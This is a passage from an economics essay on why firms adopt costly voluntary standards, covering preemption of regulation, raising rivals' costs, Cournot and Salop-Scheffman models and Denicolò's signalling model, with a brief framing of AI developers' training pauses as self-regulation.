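# Why firms adopt costly voluntary standards: raising rivals' costs, preempting regulation, and the case of an AI developer's pause

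## Why firms adopt costly standards that no law requires

Firms sometimes accept restraints that no law imposes on them. Economists call this self-regulation and reserve "regulation" for restraints that a government imposes. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting future regulations*, cite financial exchanges, professional licensing, safety standards, and limits on advertising and entertainment content as examples. They also quote a 1995 newspaper report that six large Wall Street securities firms agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives trading in the hope of avoiding legal restrictions.

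A related term, overcompliance, means doing more than current law requires, at a cost to the firm. It can be hard to prove, as Sushenjit Bandyopadhyay and John Horowitz found when they studied water pollution for *Beyond Compliance*, a 2001 workshop of the US Environmental Protection Agency. One sewage plant in Maryland released wastewater with about 8 milligrams per litre of BOD, a measure of organic pollution, where its permit allowed 20 to 30 depending on the season. Plants across the country showed similar gaps, but such gaps do not prove that anyone paid for extra cleanliness. The permit might be so loose that meeting it costs nothing, the available equipment might clean either less than the permit requires or more, or a limit on some other pollutant might be what constrains the plant. Discharges also vary at random, so a plant that wants never to exceed its limit has to aim below it.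 Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz rejected the first explanation because an earlier estimate put the cost of removing one more ton of BOD in the pulp and paper industry at about $13,000. They left most of the others open. Anyone who claims that a firm has restrained itself at a cost therefore has to show what the firm would otherwise have done and what the difference cost.

Voluntary standards are puzzling when they impose real costs on the firms that adopt them. A firm that pays for cleaner or safer production while its competitors do not will have higher costs and can expect to lose business to them. Economists usually expect firms to avoid such costs until a government makes avoidance more expensive. The economist Thomas Lyon, writing for the Cato Institute (2003), noted that a more cynical view of regulation does not explain the behaviour any better. On that view, firms use the state's power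 of coercion to burden their competitors, which gives them no obvious reason to start by taking on costs themselves.

### Two strategic answers

Lyon's own explanation is that firms restrain themselves to influence what the government does next. They can push policy in either of two directions.

A firm or an industry may restrain itself to preempt a rule, so that the public and legislators lose interest in imposing one or settle for something milder. The restraint costs less than the rule would have, and the firm keeps the freedom to choose its own methods. Lyon's example is Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental commitments. The American chemical industry's trade association made it a condition of membership after the Bhopal disaster, in which a release of toxic chemicals from a Union Carbide plant in India killed thousands of people.

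Alternatively, a firm may want to bring about a rule that would burden its competitors more than itself, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. By meeting the higher standard voluntarily, the firm may convince legislators that others can meet it too. Lyon's example is DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. In 1988 DuPont volunteered to stop making them altogether, when the international treaty required only a 50 percent cut. Two years later governments tightened the treaty to a full phase-out, and DuPont, which was ahead in developing substitutes, gained more from the change than any other firm.

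Firms pursuing either strategy can take the same action and announce it in the same way, but they hope for different results. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, points out that a firm trying to preempt a rule would prefer that the rule never pass, whereas a firm trying to raise rivals' costs may welcome the rule and even lobby for it. If the legislature drops the subject, preemption has succeeded, but a firm that hoped to raise its rivals' costs has wasted its money.

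### Explanations that do not run through government

Some voluntary restraint has nothing to do with legislators, and any test of the two strategies has to rule these other explanations out first.

Firms may adopt a costly standard because their customers will pay for it. The *Beyond Compliance* proceedings report that DuPont put 25 percent recycled material into Tyvek, a plastic used for mailing envelopes, because Federal Express and the US Postal Service wanted recycled envelopes. DuPont did not change the Tyvek it sold for construction and protective clothing, whose buyers did not want recycled material. When a standard follows demand this closely, there is little need to look for a political motive. The explanation is weaker where customers cannot see what the firm has done. Denicolò doubts that it applies to cleaner manufacturing processes or to goods that firms sell only to other firms.

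Restraint may also save money. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, helped Dow Chemical cut toxic emissions at a Michigan plant by 37 percent while saving $5.6 million a year. According to Lyon's Cato Institute article, the group then approached 65 other firms, all of which declined to try something similar. They may have overlooked easy savings, or Dow's plant may have been unusual. Some savings also depend on regulation. In another case from the EPA workshop, the oil company Conoco spent $560,000 to bring the emissions of 16 gas wells close to zero. It saved $60,000 worth of product a year, and more than $2 million in the costs of complying with existing rules.

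Firms also face pressure from people with some hold over them, such as campaigners who can organise a boycott, employees who can leave, and investors who fear a lawsuit or a scandal. Such pressure can work even on organisations that face little market discipline. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz kept community or management pressure on their list of possible reasons, though most of the plants they studied were publicly owned utilities.

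Finally, the people who run a firm may believe its activities are harmful and accept lower profits to reduce the harm. Sincere concern is the hardest of these explanations to separate from the strategic ones, because it does not predict any particular attitude to regulation. A manager who cares about a harm has good reason to want a law, since competitors may otherwise cause the harm that the firm has given up causing. But an equally sincere manager may think the proposed law is bad and oppose it. Motives can also be mixed, since a firm can act on sincere concern more easily when the standard is cheap to meet.

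Lyon thought that cost savings and green customers had a modest influence on corporate environmentalism, and that most of it worked through regulatory policy. His evidence was a handful of cases, some of them anecdotes from a conference, so this is only a reasonable starting hypothesis.

### How economists came to the question

The standard starting point for the idea that firms might want regulation is *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 paper by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation they live under, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He named four things an industry may seek from the state: money, control over the entry of new competitors, power over substitutes and complementary products, and fixed prices. He thought control over entry was usually worth more than money, because an industry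 that wins a cash subsidy has to share it with every newcomer the subsidy attracts. He observed that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since the board's creation in 1938.

One of Stigler's examples is close to what economists now call raising rivals' costs. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared all 48 states and found that limits were stricter where rail hauls were short, which is where trucks threatened railroads most, and looser where many farmers owned trucks and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks,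 but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that readers came to identify the article with "regulatory capture", a phrase Stigler never used in it. His central claim has not held up well in its strongest form, and a fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, an economist in the same tradition, has defended a milder version. As Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises it, rules that do some good for health or safety can still favour large firms over small ones. For example, when companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, established ones can bear the expense more easily than small innovators can. Stigler saw that large firms cannot count on this advantage. He wrote that small firms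 have more influence in politics than in the market, and when the government allocated quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

The best-known image in this literature comes from Bruce Yandle, who in 1976 joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, where he reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics but found that many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that representatives of the affected industries did not always object to costly rules, and were occasionally afraid that he would get rid of them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this using the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down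 legal competitors for a day. On this account, a rule does best when it has both kinds of supporter, one to supply the public justification and the other with money at stake. Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Inferring motives from such alliances is risky, because the presence of a bootlegger does not make the Baptist insincere or the law a bad one.

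Firms that restrain themselves, which neither Stigler nor Yandle was writing about, drew economists' attention in the 1990s, when voluntary action became a prominent part of American environmental policy. After President Clinton's proposal for an energy tax failed in 1993, his administration fell back on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Companies also made their own pledges. Some campaigners suspected that firms had designed a few of these to keep stricter policies from emerging, as the president of Friends of the Earth put it. Lyon and Maxwell, who quote that remark, surveyed the field in their 2004 book *Corporate Environmentalism and Public Policy*. By then, economists had formal models of how firms preempt a rule. In a 1995 paper, Seema Arora and Shubhashis Gangopadhyay had suggested the opposite, that a firm might exceed a standard to bring on a stricter one, and Denicolò later turned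 this idea into a full model.

AI developers have proposed, and in a few cases carried out, delays in training or releasing more capable models. A delay that no law requires is a form of self-regulation, so these delays have revived the question of why firms regulate themselves. A developer that pauses could be trying to bring about a rule that would burden its competitors more, trying to prevent a stricter rule, or doing neither.

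### The tools of the models

Economists model both strategies as games, which specify who moves when, what each player knows, and what each player gets in the end. They solve a game with several stages by starting from the last one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the method with two prisoners who have agreed to stay silent. The first chooses, and the second sees his choice before making her own. If he has stayed silent, she goes free by confessing and serves two years by staying silent. If he has confessed, she serves five years by confessing and ten by staying silent. She confesses in both cases. He can work this out in advance, so he expects ten years if he stays silent and five if he confesses, and he confesses too. In a model of self-regulation, the firm usually moves first and the government or the voters move last. The analysis therefore starts with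 how they would respond to each level of restraint, then works out which level the firm would choose.

This simple procedure works only when every player can see everything that matters. Often one player has private information. For example, a firm may know what it would cost to meet a stricter standard while the government can only guess. The firm cannot settle the matter by saying the cost is low, because a firm that would profit from the rule either way would say so even if it were false. Economists call such statements cheap talk. A costly action can be more informative. *Markets with asymmetric information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of that year's economics prize, credits Michael Spence with showing when the better-informed side of a market can credibly convey what it knows through a costly action, which economists call a signal. His example was education,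 which may show an employer that a worker is productive. A signal works when it costs more, or brings less benefit, for those who lack the quality in question, so that they have less reason to imitate it. By the same logic, a firm that adopts a cleaner technology early may show that its cost of using the technology is low.

The last tool is a model of competition, which converts costs into profits. In Cournot competition each firm decides how much to produce, and the market then sets the price. Suppose that there are two firms, with outputs x₁ and x₂, and that the price equals 1 minus total output. Each unit costs firm 1 an amount c₁ to make and costs firm 2 an amount c₂. Firm 1's profit is then

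x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂) − c₁x₁.

If firm 1 takes its competitor's output as given, it does best by producing x₁ = (1 − x₂ − c₁)/2. The same reasoning gives x₂ = (1 − x₁ − c₂)/2 for firm 2. The market is in equilibrium when both equations hold at once, since neither firm can then gain by changing its output alone. Solving them together gives

x₁ = (1 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3, and a price of (1 + c₁ + c₂)/3.

Subtract c₁ from the price, and firm 1's margin on each unit turns out to equal its output. Its profit is therefore its output squared:

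profit of firm 1 = (1 − 2c₁ + c₂)²/9.

The formula holds as long as both firms produce something. In it, a firm's own cost has twice the weight of its competitor's cost and the opposite sign.

If production costs nothing, each of the two firms produces 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns a profit of 1/9. A monopolist in the same market would produce 1/2 and earn 1/4, more than the 2/9 the two competitors earn together. Osborne shows in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium* that, in this model generally, both firms would earn more if both produced somewhat less. An agreement among competitors to produce less can therefore be profitable even when no government is involved.

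If firm 1 adopts a standard that adds 0.1 to its unit cost and firm 2 does not, firm 1's profit falls by 36 percent to 0.64/9, or about 0.071, and firm 2's rises to about 0.134. If a law then imposes the same cost of 0.1 on firm 2, both firms earn 0.09. That is more than firm 1 earned when it bore the cost alone, but less than it would have earned with no standard. A rule that costs both firms the same can thus reduce the loss to a firm that has already adopted a standard, but it doesn't give the firm a reason to adopt one in the first place. To do that, the rule has to cost the competitor more than it costs the firm, by a margin that follows from the condition Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out in 1983.

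## When a cost imposed on the whole industry raises one firm's profit

An early example of this strategy comes from American coal mining, where a large producer allegedly induced the miners' union to use a wage agreement to drive up wages across the industry, including at the producer's own mines. The large firms relied more on machinery than their small competitors did, so higher wages raised the small firms' costs more. If wages make up 20 percent of one firm's costs and 50 percent of another's, a 10 percent wage increase adds 2 percent to the first firm's costs and 5 percent to the second's. Oliver Williamson analysed the case in 1968. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, dates the first formal model of the strategy to Salop and Scheffman's work fifteen years later.

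### The price must rise by more than the firm's own cost

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modeled a market with one large firm and many small ones. Each small firm takes the market price as given and produces until the cost of one more unit, its marginal cost, equals that price. The large firm serves the remaining customers and can choose its price. If a rule raises the small firms' marginal costs, they supply less at any given price, and the large firm can charge more for the same output. Because its profit is its output times the difference between price and average cost, the large firm gains if the rule raises the price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. It may gain still more by adjusting its output.

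How far the price rises depends on how buyers and the small firms respond. For a small cost increase, and with the large firm's output held fixed,

price increase = m / (1 + d/((1 − s)e)).

Here m is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost and s is the large firm's share of the market. When the price rises by 1 percent, buyers cut their purchases by d percent and the small firms expand their supply by e percent. With s at 60 percent, d at 0.5 and e at 2, the price rises by about 62 percent of m, so the large firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than that. If buyers are more sensitive to price and d is 2, the figure drops to 29 percent.

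At the time, antitrust economists were more familiar with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave and then raises its prices. A firm with a large market share loses money faster than its victims while prices are low, and it cannot be sure of earning the money back. Raising rivals' costs requires no such losses, because competitors with higher costs quickly cut their output and the price rises. The competitors do not have to leave the market. Scheffman and Higgins add in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs* that a cost increase can work very well against small firms that can easily expand or return, while predatory pricing cannot work against them.

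These advantages come only from the rule, however, and until it takes effect, any voluntary restraint still costs the firm money.

### Rules that raise profits across an industry

In some markets, a costly rule can benefit most firms, or even all of them. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, studied a competitive industry in which no firm is large enough to set the price. According to Farzin and Akao's (2013) summary of the results in *Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard*, an environmental rule can raise every firm's profit if newcomers cannot easily enter, because it makes the right to use the environment scarce and therefore valuable. If firms differ in their costs, the rule may help low-cost firms and hurt high-cost ones, even when entry is open.

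The gain depends on the rule raising marginal cost by more than average cost. Suppose an industry makes 80 units in modern plants at $4 each and 20 units in old plants at $10 each, and buyers want all 100 units at any price in this range. The price will be $10, since nobody would run the old plants for less. If a rule adds $2 per unit at the old plants and 50 cents at the modern ones, the price rises to $12 and the modern plants earn $1.50 more per unit. The old plants break even both before and after the rule.

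Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, argue that a group of competitive firms could gain even from a rule that raised only its own costs, provided that the rule raised the cost of the units that were most expensive to produce. The higher price on everything the group sells would outweigh the extra cost of those few units. Such a rule works like an agreement to produce less, which competing firms would find hard to reach or enforce by themselves. A single dominant firm would gain nothing from raising only its own costs, because it can already cut its output whenever it likes.

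*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) shows that small rivals also earn higher profits if they end up producing more and their marginal cost has risen by more than their average cost. These rivals may therefore have reason to support a rule that looks designed to harm them.

### How unequal the burden has to be

The simple Cournot model rules out gains of this kind, because every unit costs the same to make and marginal and average cost are therefore equal. Suppose that two firms start with no costs, and a rule then adds a to the first firm's unit cost and b to its rival's. The first firm's output changes from 1/3 to (1 − 2a + b)/3, and its profit is its output squared. Its profit therefore rises only if

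b > 2a.

This is Salop and Scheffman's condition in another form. The price rises by (a + b)/3, which is more than a exactly when b is more than twice a.

With n firms, the first firm's output after the rule is

(1 − na + the sum of its rivals' cost increases)/(n + 1),

compared with 1/(n + 1) before. The firm gains if its rivals' cost increases add up to more than n times its own. If each of the n − 1 rivals bears the same increase b, and all of them keep producing, this becomes

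b > a × n/(n − 1).

For the firm's profit to rise, each rival's burden has to be more than 1.5 times the firm's own in a market of three firms, 1.25 times in a market of five, and about 1.11 times in a market of ten. A small cost advantage can therefore be enough in a market with many competitors, as long as the rule burdens all of them.

In the following figures for two firms, the rule always adds 1/8 to the first firm's unit cost, while the amount it adds to the rival's varies.

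| | No rule | Rival's cost rises by 1/8 | Rival's cost rises by 1/4 | Rival's cost rises by 3/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.458 | 0.500 |
| First firm's profit | 0.111 | 0.085 | 0.111 | 0.141 |
| Rival's profit | 0.111 | 0.085 | 0.043 | 0.016 |

If the rule raises the rival's costs by twice as much as the first firm's, the first firm's profit does not change. If it raises them by three times as much, the first firm's profit rises by 27 percent and the rival loses most of its profit. In that case, the price rises by 50 percent and buyers buy a quarter less.

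### Where unequal burdens come from

A firm may know how to meet the standard more cheaply than its rivals. In Denicolò's model, this advantage comes from technology that the firm owns and its rival cannot use, such as a patented process. The advantage ends once competitors can copy the technology, comply another way or license it cheaply.

Size can have a similar effect, because some compliance costs are the same for large and small firms. Testing and paperwork that cost $1 million a year add 10 cents per unit for a firm that sells 10 million units and $1 per unit for a firm that sells 1 million. But a fixed cost does not change the cost of making one more unit, so a small firm that stays in business has no reason to produce less. The large firm benefits only if the cost drives some competitors out or discourages others from entering. *Predation through Regulation* (Bartel and Thomas, 1985)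 cites research showing that small mines closed as a result of the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969.

Size thresholds can favor either large or small firms. A large firm would want a threshold low enough to include its competitors, while a firm just below the threshold would want the rule to stay as it is. Enforcement can also favor firms of a particular size. Bartel and Thomas found that in the mid-1970s American workplace-safety inspectors were harder on small firms, per worker, than on large ones, though this difference had largely disappeared by 1978.

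Many rules are also stricter for new products or plants than for existing ones. American air-pollution rules set tighter standards for new plants and for regions where the air was already clean. Both provisions burdened the South and West more than the older industrial regions. Workplace-safety rules gave unionised firms an advantage because many of them were already safer and had to spend less to comply than their non-union competitors.

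Bartel and Thomas tried to measure these effects by comparing manufacturing industries between 1974 and 1978. They estimated that regulation affected the return on assets more favourably in the most unionised industries than in industries with no unions, by 12.8 percent of the average return. The corresponding figure for industries concentrated in the North and Midwest was 8.7 percent. The advantage of size was weak and disappeared once the average plant had about 205 workers. Regulation still reduced profits in an industry with average unionisation, location and plant size. Bartel and Thomas used data on industries, not individual firms, and considered their profit figures poor, so the study is stronger evidence that burdens were unequal than that particular firms gained.

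A rule that keeps newcomers out can raise an existing firm's profit even if it burdens every firm equally. In an example of Denicolò's, one firm has the market to itself and a second is considering whether to enter. Suppose that entry costs 0.1. Without a rule, the newcomer would enter because it would earn 0.111, and the first firm would also earn 0.111. A rule that adds 1/8 to both firms' unit costs would cut the newcomer's earnings to 0.085, less than the cost of entry. The first firm would remain a monopolist and earn 0.191, despite its higher costs. Ryan (2012) points out in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* that ordinary estimates of compliance costs leave out such effects. Ryan therefore built a model of the American cement industry that included the effects of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments on entry, investment and market power.

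### When the strategy fails

A firm's advantage may not last. In the two-firm case above, the first firm gains when the rival's cost rises by 3/8, but loses if the rival finds a way to comply for less than 1/4. Competitors have good reason to look for cheaper methods, and a rule that applies to the whole industry gives equipment makers and consultants a larger market for such methods.

Exempting some rivals can be just as damaging to the firm's profit. In a market of five firms, a firm gains only if its four rivals' cost increases add up to more than five times its own. If the rule covers all four equally, each must bear more than 1.25 times the firm's burden. If it exempts one, the other three must each bear more than 1.67 times that burden, and if it exempts two, the remaining two must each bear more than 2.5 times. It makes no difference whether the exempt competitors are small domestic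 firms or foreign producers the government cannot reach, because both keep their old costs and expand when the price rises.

The firm also needs customers who will keep buying when the price rises. If they can easily switch to another industry's product, the price can't rise much, and the firm is left with its own compliance cost. The rule might also make the product less attractive. In the two-firm case, the first firm's gain disappears if the most that any buyer would pay falls by one eighth.

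A firm with low compliance costs also cannot assume that a stricter standard will favour it. In Farzin and Akao's model, two firms compete on the environmental quality of their products, and the low-cost firm chooses the higher quality. A moderate minimum standard forces the high-cost firm to improve its product. This makes further quality less valuable to the low-cost firm, which then reduces its own. The standard always lowers the low-cost firm's profit and can raise the high-cost firm's. The model makes the strong assumption that market shares are fixed, but the firm with the better product also loses in several earlier models where firms compete on price as well. A firm that earns a premium for being cleaner or safer than its competitors may therefore prefer that no law require them to catch up.

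Rivals can also fight the rule politically. Salop and colleagues modelled this as a contest in which each side will spend up to the amount it stands to gain or lose. The rule's supporters win only if their gain exceeds their opponents' loss, that is, if the rule raises the industry's total profit. In the two-firm case they would lose, because the first firm would gain 0.030 and its rival would lose 0.095. A harsher rule would also fail, even if it forced the rival to close, because the first firm would then earn 0.191 as a monopolist with a unit cost of 1/8, less than the 0.222 that the two firms earned together before the rule.

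This contest also affects which rule a firm would choose. In an example from Salop and colleagues, one rule would bring its supporters 100 and cost their rivals 80, while another would bring the supporters 90 and cost the rivals 50. If the supporters only have to show that they could outspend the opposition, they prefer the first rule. If they have to spend as much as their rivals would lose, they prefer the second, which leaves them with 40 instead of 20. For the same reason, potential entrants are cheaper to target than established competitors. They have not yet invested in the market, so they have less to lose and will spend less on opposing the rule.

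Real contests may be less even than this, because opponents may fail to organise and the model leaves out everyone outside the industry, including consumers. Public support for a rule can offset the firm's disadvantage, so a firm pursuing this strategy has an interest in how the government judges the rule's costs and benefits.

### Critics who think the strategy rarely pays

Most of the controversy has been about private methods of raising rivals' costs. According to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with electric utilities in 1914 to withhold power from its competitors. Boudreaux's *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock* (1990) argued that the theorists had not thought enough about how rivals would respond to such schemes. If an orange-juice maker tried to buy exclusive rights to the juiciest oranges, the growers would have an incentive to tell its competitors,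 who would then bid for the oranges themselves. Defenders of the theory replied that the competitors would usually be outbid, because consumers, who would also lose from a monopoly, are too dispersed to contribute to a rival bid. Boudreaux answered that this assumes the monopoly already exists.

His objection is weaker when a law imposes the cost. A competitor can outbid another firm for oranges, but it cannot pay for an exemption from a legal requirement that applies to everyone. It can avoid or reduce the cost only by defeating the rule politically or finding a cheaper way to comply.

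Other critics have attacked the evidence for the theory. The judge Frank Easterbrook recommended leaving it to academics for the foreseeable future. Scheffman, one of its inventors, had seen how poorly it could fit the facts. As a young economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, he worked on a case against the major oil companies for allegedly squeezing independent gasoline sellers by buying up crude oil. The companies' documents were full of concern about the independents and hints of plans to shut them out. But the independents were gaining market share, partly because the major companies were selling them more gasoline.

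Scheffman and Higgins found no convincing evidence that raising rivals' costs had been a significant problem historically, except where firms used the government to exclude competitors. They thought regulators should pay more attention to this exception. It covers the strategy discussed here, so much of the critics' case does not apply. But this does not show that firms often obtain such rules, or that a firm's profit explains why a particular rule exists. Salop and colleagues acknowledged in 1984 that there was little decisive evidence for such claims, and proposed using the model mainly to eliminate explanations. The hope of profit cannot explain a rule that could not plausibly have increased a firm's profit by raising rivals' costs. Even where it could have, the rule may have been a response to a real harm.

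## How exceeding a standard can bring on a stricter rule

A firm that would profit from a stricter rule needs a government willing to make one. A government that cares about the public will want to know what the rule would cost, and it cannot rely on the industry's word. In *Toward a theoretical model of voluntary overcompliance*, Arora and Gangopadhyay (1995) hinted that overcompliance by some firms could serve as a "signal to the lawmakers to tighten up restrictions" on the whole industry. Denicolò worked out when a firm would pay to send such a signal and when a government would have good reason to act on it.

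### The firms, the government and what each of them knows

In Denicolò's model, two firms sell the same product over two periods. Each can use a dirty technology, which costs nothing per unit but harms other people, or a clean one, which does no harm. The clean technology costs the more efficient firm θ per unit and its rival θ + c. Both firms know whether θ is low or high, but the government knows only the two possible values and how likely each is.

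In the first period there is no rule. The efficient firm picks a technology, and the firms compete. The government sees which technology a firm uses but not its prices or output, so it revises its estimate of the cost from that choice alone. It then decides whether to require the clean technology. In the second period the firms compete again, with or without the rule.

The analysis starts with the second period, when both firms use the dirty technology if the government has not made a rule, because the clean one would only add to their costs. The rival also uses the dirty technology in the first period. Because a rule would hurt the rival, the rival would call the clean technology expensive whether or not this was true. The government therefore ignores its complaints.

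That leaves the efficient firm, which has one possible reason to adopt the clean technology early. It may bring on the rule. Adoption pays if

zδ × (profit with the rule − profit without it) > profit if both firms are dirty − profit if it alone is clean.

The right-hand side is what the firm gives up in the first period. On the left, z is the probability that the government responds with a rule, and δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first. δ can exceed 1 because it reflects how long each period lasts as well as how much the firm discounts the future.

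The government tries to maximize social welfare, which is the firms' profits plus the buyers' surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay beyond the price) minus the harm. A rule removes the harm but also raises costs and reduces output.

### What has to be true before a signal can work

In a constructed example, an efficient firm and its rival compete in a Cournot market where the price is 1 minus total output. The clean technology costs the efficient firm either 1/16 or 1/8 per unit, and the rival pays 1/4 more in either case. Each dirty unit does harm worth 0.21. The government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the cost is low.

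| | Both firms dirty | Only the efficient firm clean | Both clean, under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean cost is low (1/16)** | | | |
| Efficient firm's profit | 0.1111 | 0.0851 | 0.1567 |
| Rival's profit | 0.1111 | 0.1254 | 0.0213 |
| Welfare | 0.3044 | 0.3447 | 0.3247 |
| **Clean cost is high (1/8)** | | | |
| Efficient firm's profit | 0.1111 | 0.0625 | 0.1406 |
| Rival's profit | 0.1111 | 0.1406 | 0.0156 |
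| Welfare | 0.3044 | 0.3197 | 0.2813 |

Denicolò derives three conditions for overcompliance to work as a signal, and the example meets all of them.

The efficient firm has to gain from the rule whether its cost, θ, is low or high. In this market, that requires the rival's disadvantage, c, to be greater than θ, so the rule must burden the rival more than twice as much as the efficient firm. Here c is 1/4, which is greater than even the high cost of 1/8. The condition matters because a high-cost firm that gains from the rule has a reason to claim that its costs are low, so the government cannot rely on what the firm says. If c were only 1/10, the efficient firm would gain from the rule at a cost of 1/16 but lose from it at 1/8. A firm with high costs would then have no reason to pretend they were low, and the government could simply ask.

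An earlier version of the model, *A Signalling Model of Environmental Overcompliance* (2000), required only that the firm gain when the cost is low. Overcompliance can still occur under this weaker condition, but the firm could convey the same information less expensively in a letter.

The rule must also raise welfare if the cost is low and reduce it if the cost is high. Otherwise the government would make the same decision whatever it learned about the cost, and the firm could not influence that decision. In the example, the rule raises welfare from 0.3044 to 0.3247 at the low cost and reduces it to 0.2813 at the high cost. This condition holds when the harm per unit is between about 0.18 and 0.245. With less harm the government would not want the rule at either cost, and with more it would want the rule at both.

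Finally, the government must be pessimistic enough about the cost that it won't regulate without further evidence. If q is the probability it assigns to the low cost, it expects welfare of 0.3247q + 0.2813(1 − q) under the rule. That exceeds 0.3044 only if q is greater than about 0.53. The government starts at 0.3, so it will not act yet. If it had started at 0.6, it would have regulated anyway, and the efficient firm would have had no reason to pay for a signal.

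The 2000 version includes an exception. An optimistic government might treat a firm's failure to adopt the clean technology as a sign of high costs and drop its planned rule. The firm might therefore adopt the technology just to keep the government from dropping the rule. Denicolò suggested that this outcome arose only because the model did not let the government regulate in the first period.

### No signal, a reliable one or a noisy one

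When its cost is low, the efficient firm gives up 0.0260 by adopting the clean technology alone (0.1111 − 0.0851), and the rule would later bring it an extra 0.0456. If the government is sure to respond, adoption is profitable when δ exceeds 0.0260/0.0456, or about 0.57. When its cost is high, the firm gives up 0.0486 and gains only 0.0295, so δ must exceed about 1.65. A low-cost firm therefore gives up less to send the signal and gains more from the rule.

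In general, for this kind of market, the minimum weight is

4θ(1 − θ) / (2(c − θ) + (c − θ)²).

It rises with the cost of the clean technology and falls as the rival's disadvantage grows.

If δ is below 0.57, the efficient firm never adopts early and the government never regulates. Some worthwhile rules are never made, because only the efficient firm could have shown that they were cheap to follow, and adopting early was not worth the cost to that firm.

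If δ is between 0.57 and 1.65, the firm adopts the clean technology when the cost is low and keeps the dirty one when it is high. The government can therefore infer the cost from the firm's choice, and it regulates exactly when it should. This separating equilibrium is the only equilibrium in that range.

Above 1.65, adoption no longer reliably signals low costs. If the government always responded to early adoption with a rule, a high-cost firm would adopt too. The government would then learn nothing from adoption, its belief would stay at 0.3, and it would not regulate. But if only low-cost firms adopted, the government could not ignore adoption. The result is a semi-separating equilibrium, in which the low-cost firm always adopts, the high-cost firm sometimes copies it, and the government sometimes responds with a rule.

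Each side's behaviour has to leave the other indifferent. The high-cost firm copies just often enough for adoption to raise the government's belief to 0.534, the exact point at which it doesn't mind whether it regulates. If x is the probability of copying, Bayes' rule gives

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x) = 0.534,

so x is about 0.37. The government, for its part, regulates just often enough for copying to break even. At a weight of 2, that means z × 2 × 0.0295 = 0.0486, which makes z about 0.82. The probabilities need not mean that anyone tosses a coin. They can also describe how unsure each side is about what the other will do.

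In a hypothetical set of 100 such industries, 30 have low costs and 70 have high costs. The efficient firm adopts the clean technology in all 30 low-cost industries and in about 26 of the high-cost ones. The government then regulates about 46 of these 56 industries, including about 22 where the rule does more harm than good, and leaves unregulated about 5 where the rule would have been worthwhile. The gains from the good rules and the losses from the bad ones cancel exactly, because the government is indifferent between regulating and not regulating whenever it sees a firm adopt the clean technology. On average, second-period welfare is therefore no higher than if no firm had signalled.

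Denicolò calls the copying "over-overcompliance", meaning that firms exceed the standard even when a stricter one would be undesirable. In the first period, the copying raises welfare even at the high cost, from 0.304 when both firms are dirty to 0.320 when only the efficient firm is clean. But it may lead to a rule that lowers welfare. With a weight of 2 and an 82 percent chance of a rule, the expected loss is about two and a half times the first-period gain.

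Once δ passes 1.65, a more valuable future therefore makes the signal less reliable. The government regulates less often after seeing the signal, only 41 percent of the time when δ is 4. Copying does not become more common, since x depends only on the government's beliefs. This makes a short demonstration weak evidence when the rule will last a long time. For example, if a firm values the period under the rule as much as ten years of present profits, it has to bear the cost of the clean technology alone for at least six years before the government can be sure that a high-cost firm would not have done the same.

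There is another equilibrium above 1.65, in which no firm adopts early because the government would take adoption as a sign of high costs. Denicolò reasonably finds it less plausible, because low-cost firms always have more to gain from adopting.

The signal is also noisy partly because the model gives the firm few choices. Denicolò concedes that a low-cost firm might expand its first-period output to distinguish itself from imitators, but the government in the model cannot observe output. The firm also cannot adopt an even cleaner technology or start earlier. A real firm might find a way to make the signal too expensive to copy.

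### Using the rule to keep out a newcomer

The efficient firm does not need a technological advantage if the rule will keep a competitor out. In Denicolò's entry example, a newcomer has to pay a fixed cost of 0.1, and the rule leaves the first firm with a monopoly. The signalling version adds an earlier period, before the newcomer can enter, and a clean cost of either 1/8 or 1/4 for both firms.

At the low cost, the monopolist loses 0.059 in the first period by adopting the clean technology and gains 0.080 from the rule in the second. Early adoption is therefore profitable if the second period has a weight of at least 0.73. At the high cost, the required weight is 3.71, so the signal is reliable over a much wider range of weights than in the market with two established firms.

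The government knows that it is protecting a monopoly. If the clean cost is low, the rule raises the price from 0.33 to 0.56 and reduces the buyers' surplus by more than half. The rule can still be worthwhile, because it removes the harm and saves the newcomer's entry cost. Whether it is depends on the true cost when the harm per unit is between 0.086 and 0.200. (Denicolò's manuscript has 0.136 and 0.25, because of a slip in handling the entry cost.)

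### When the firm cannot switch back

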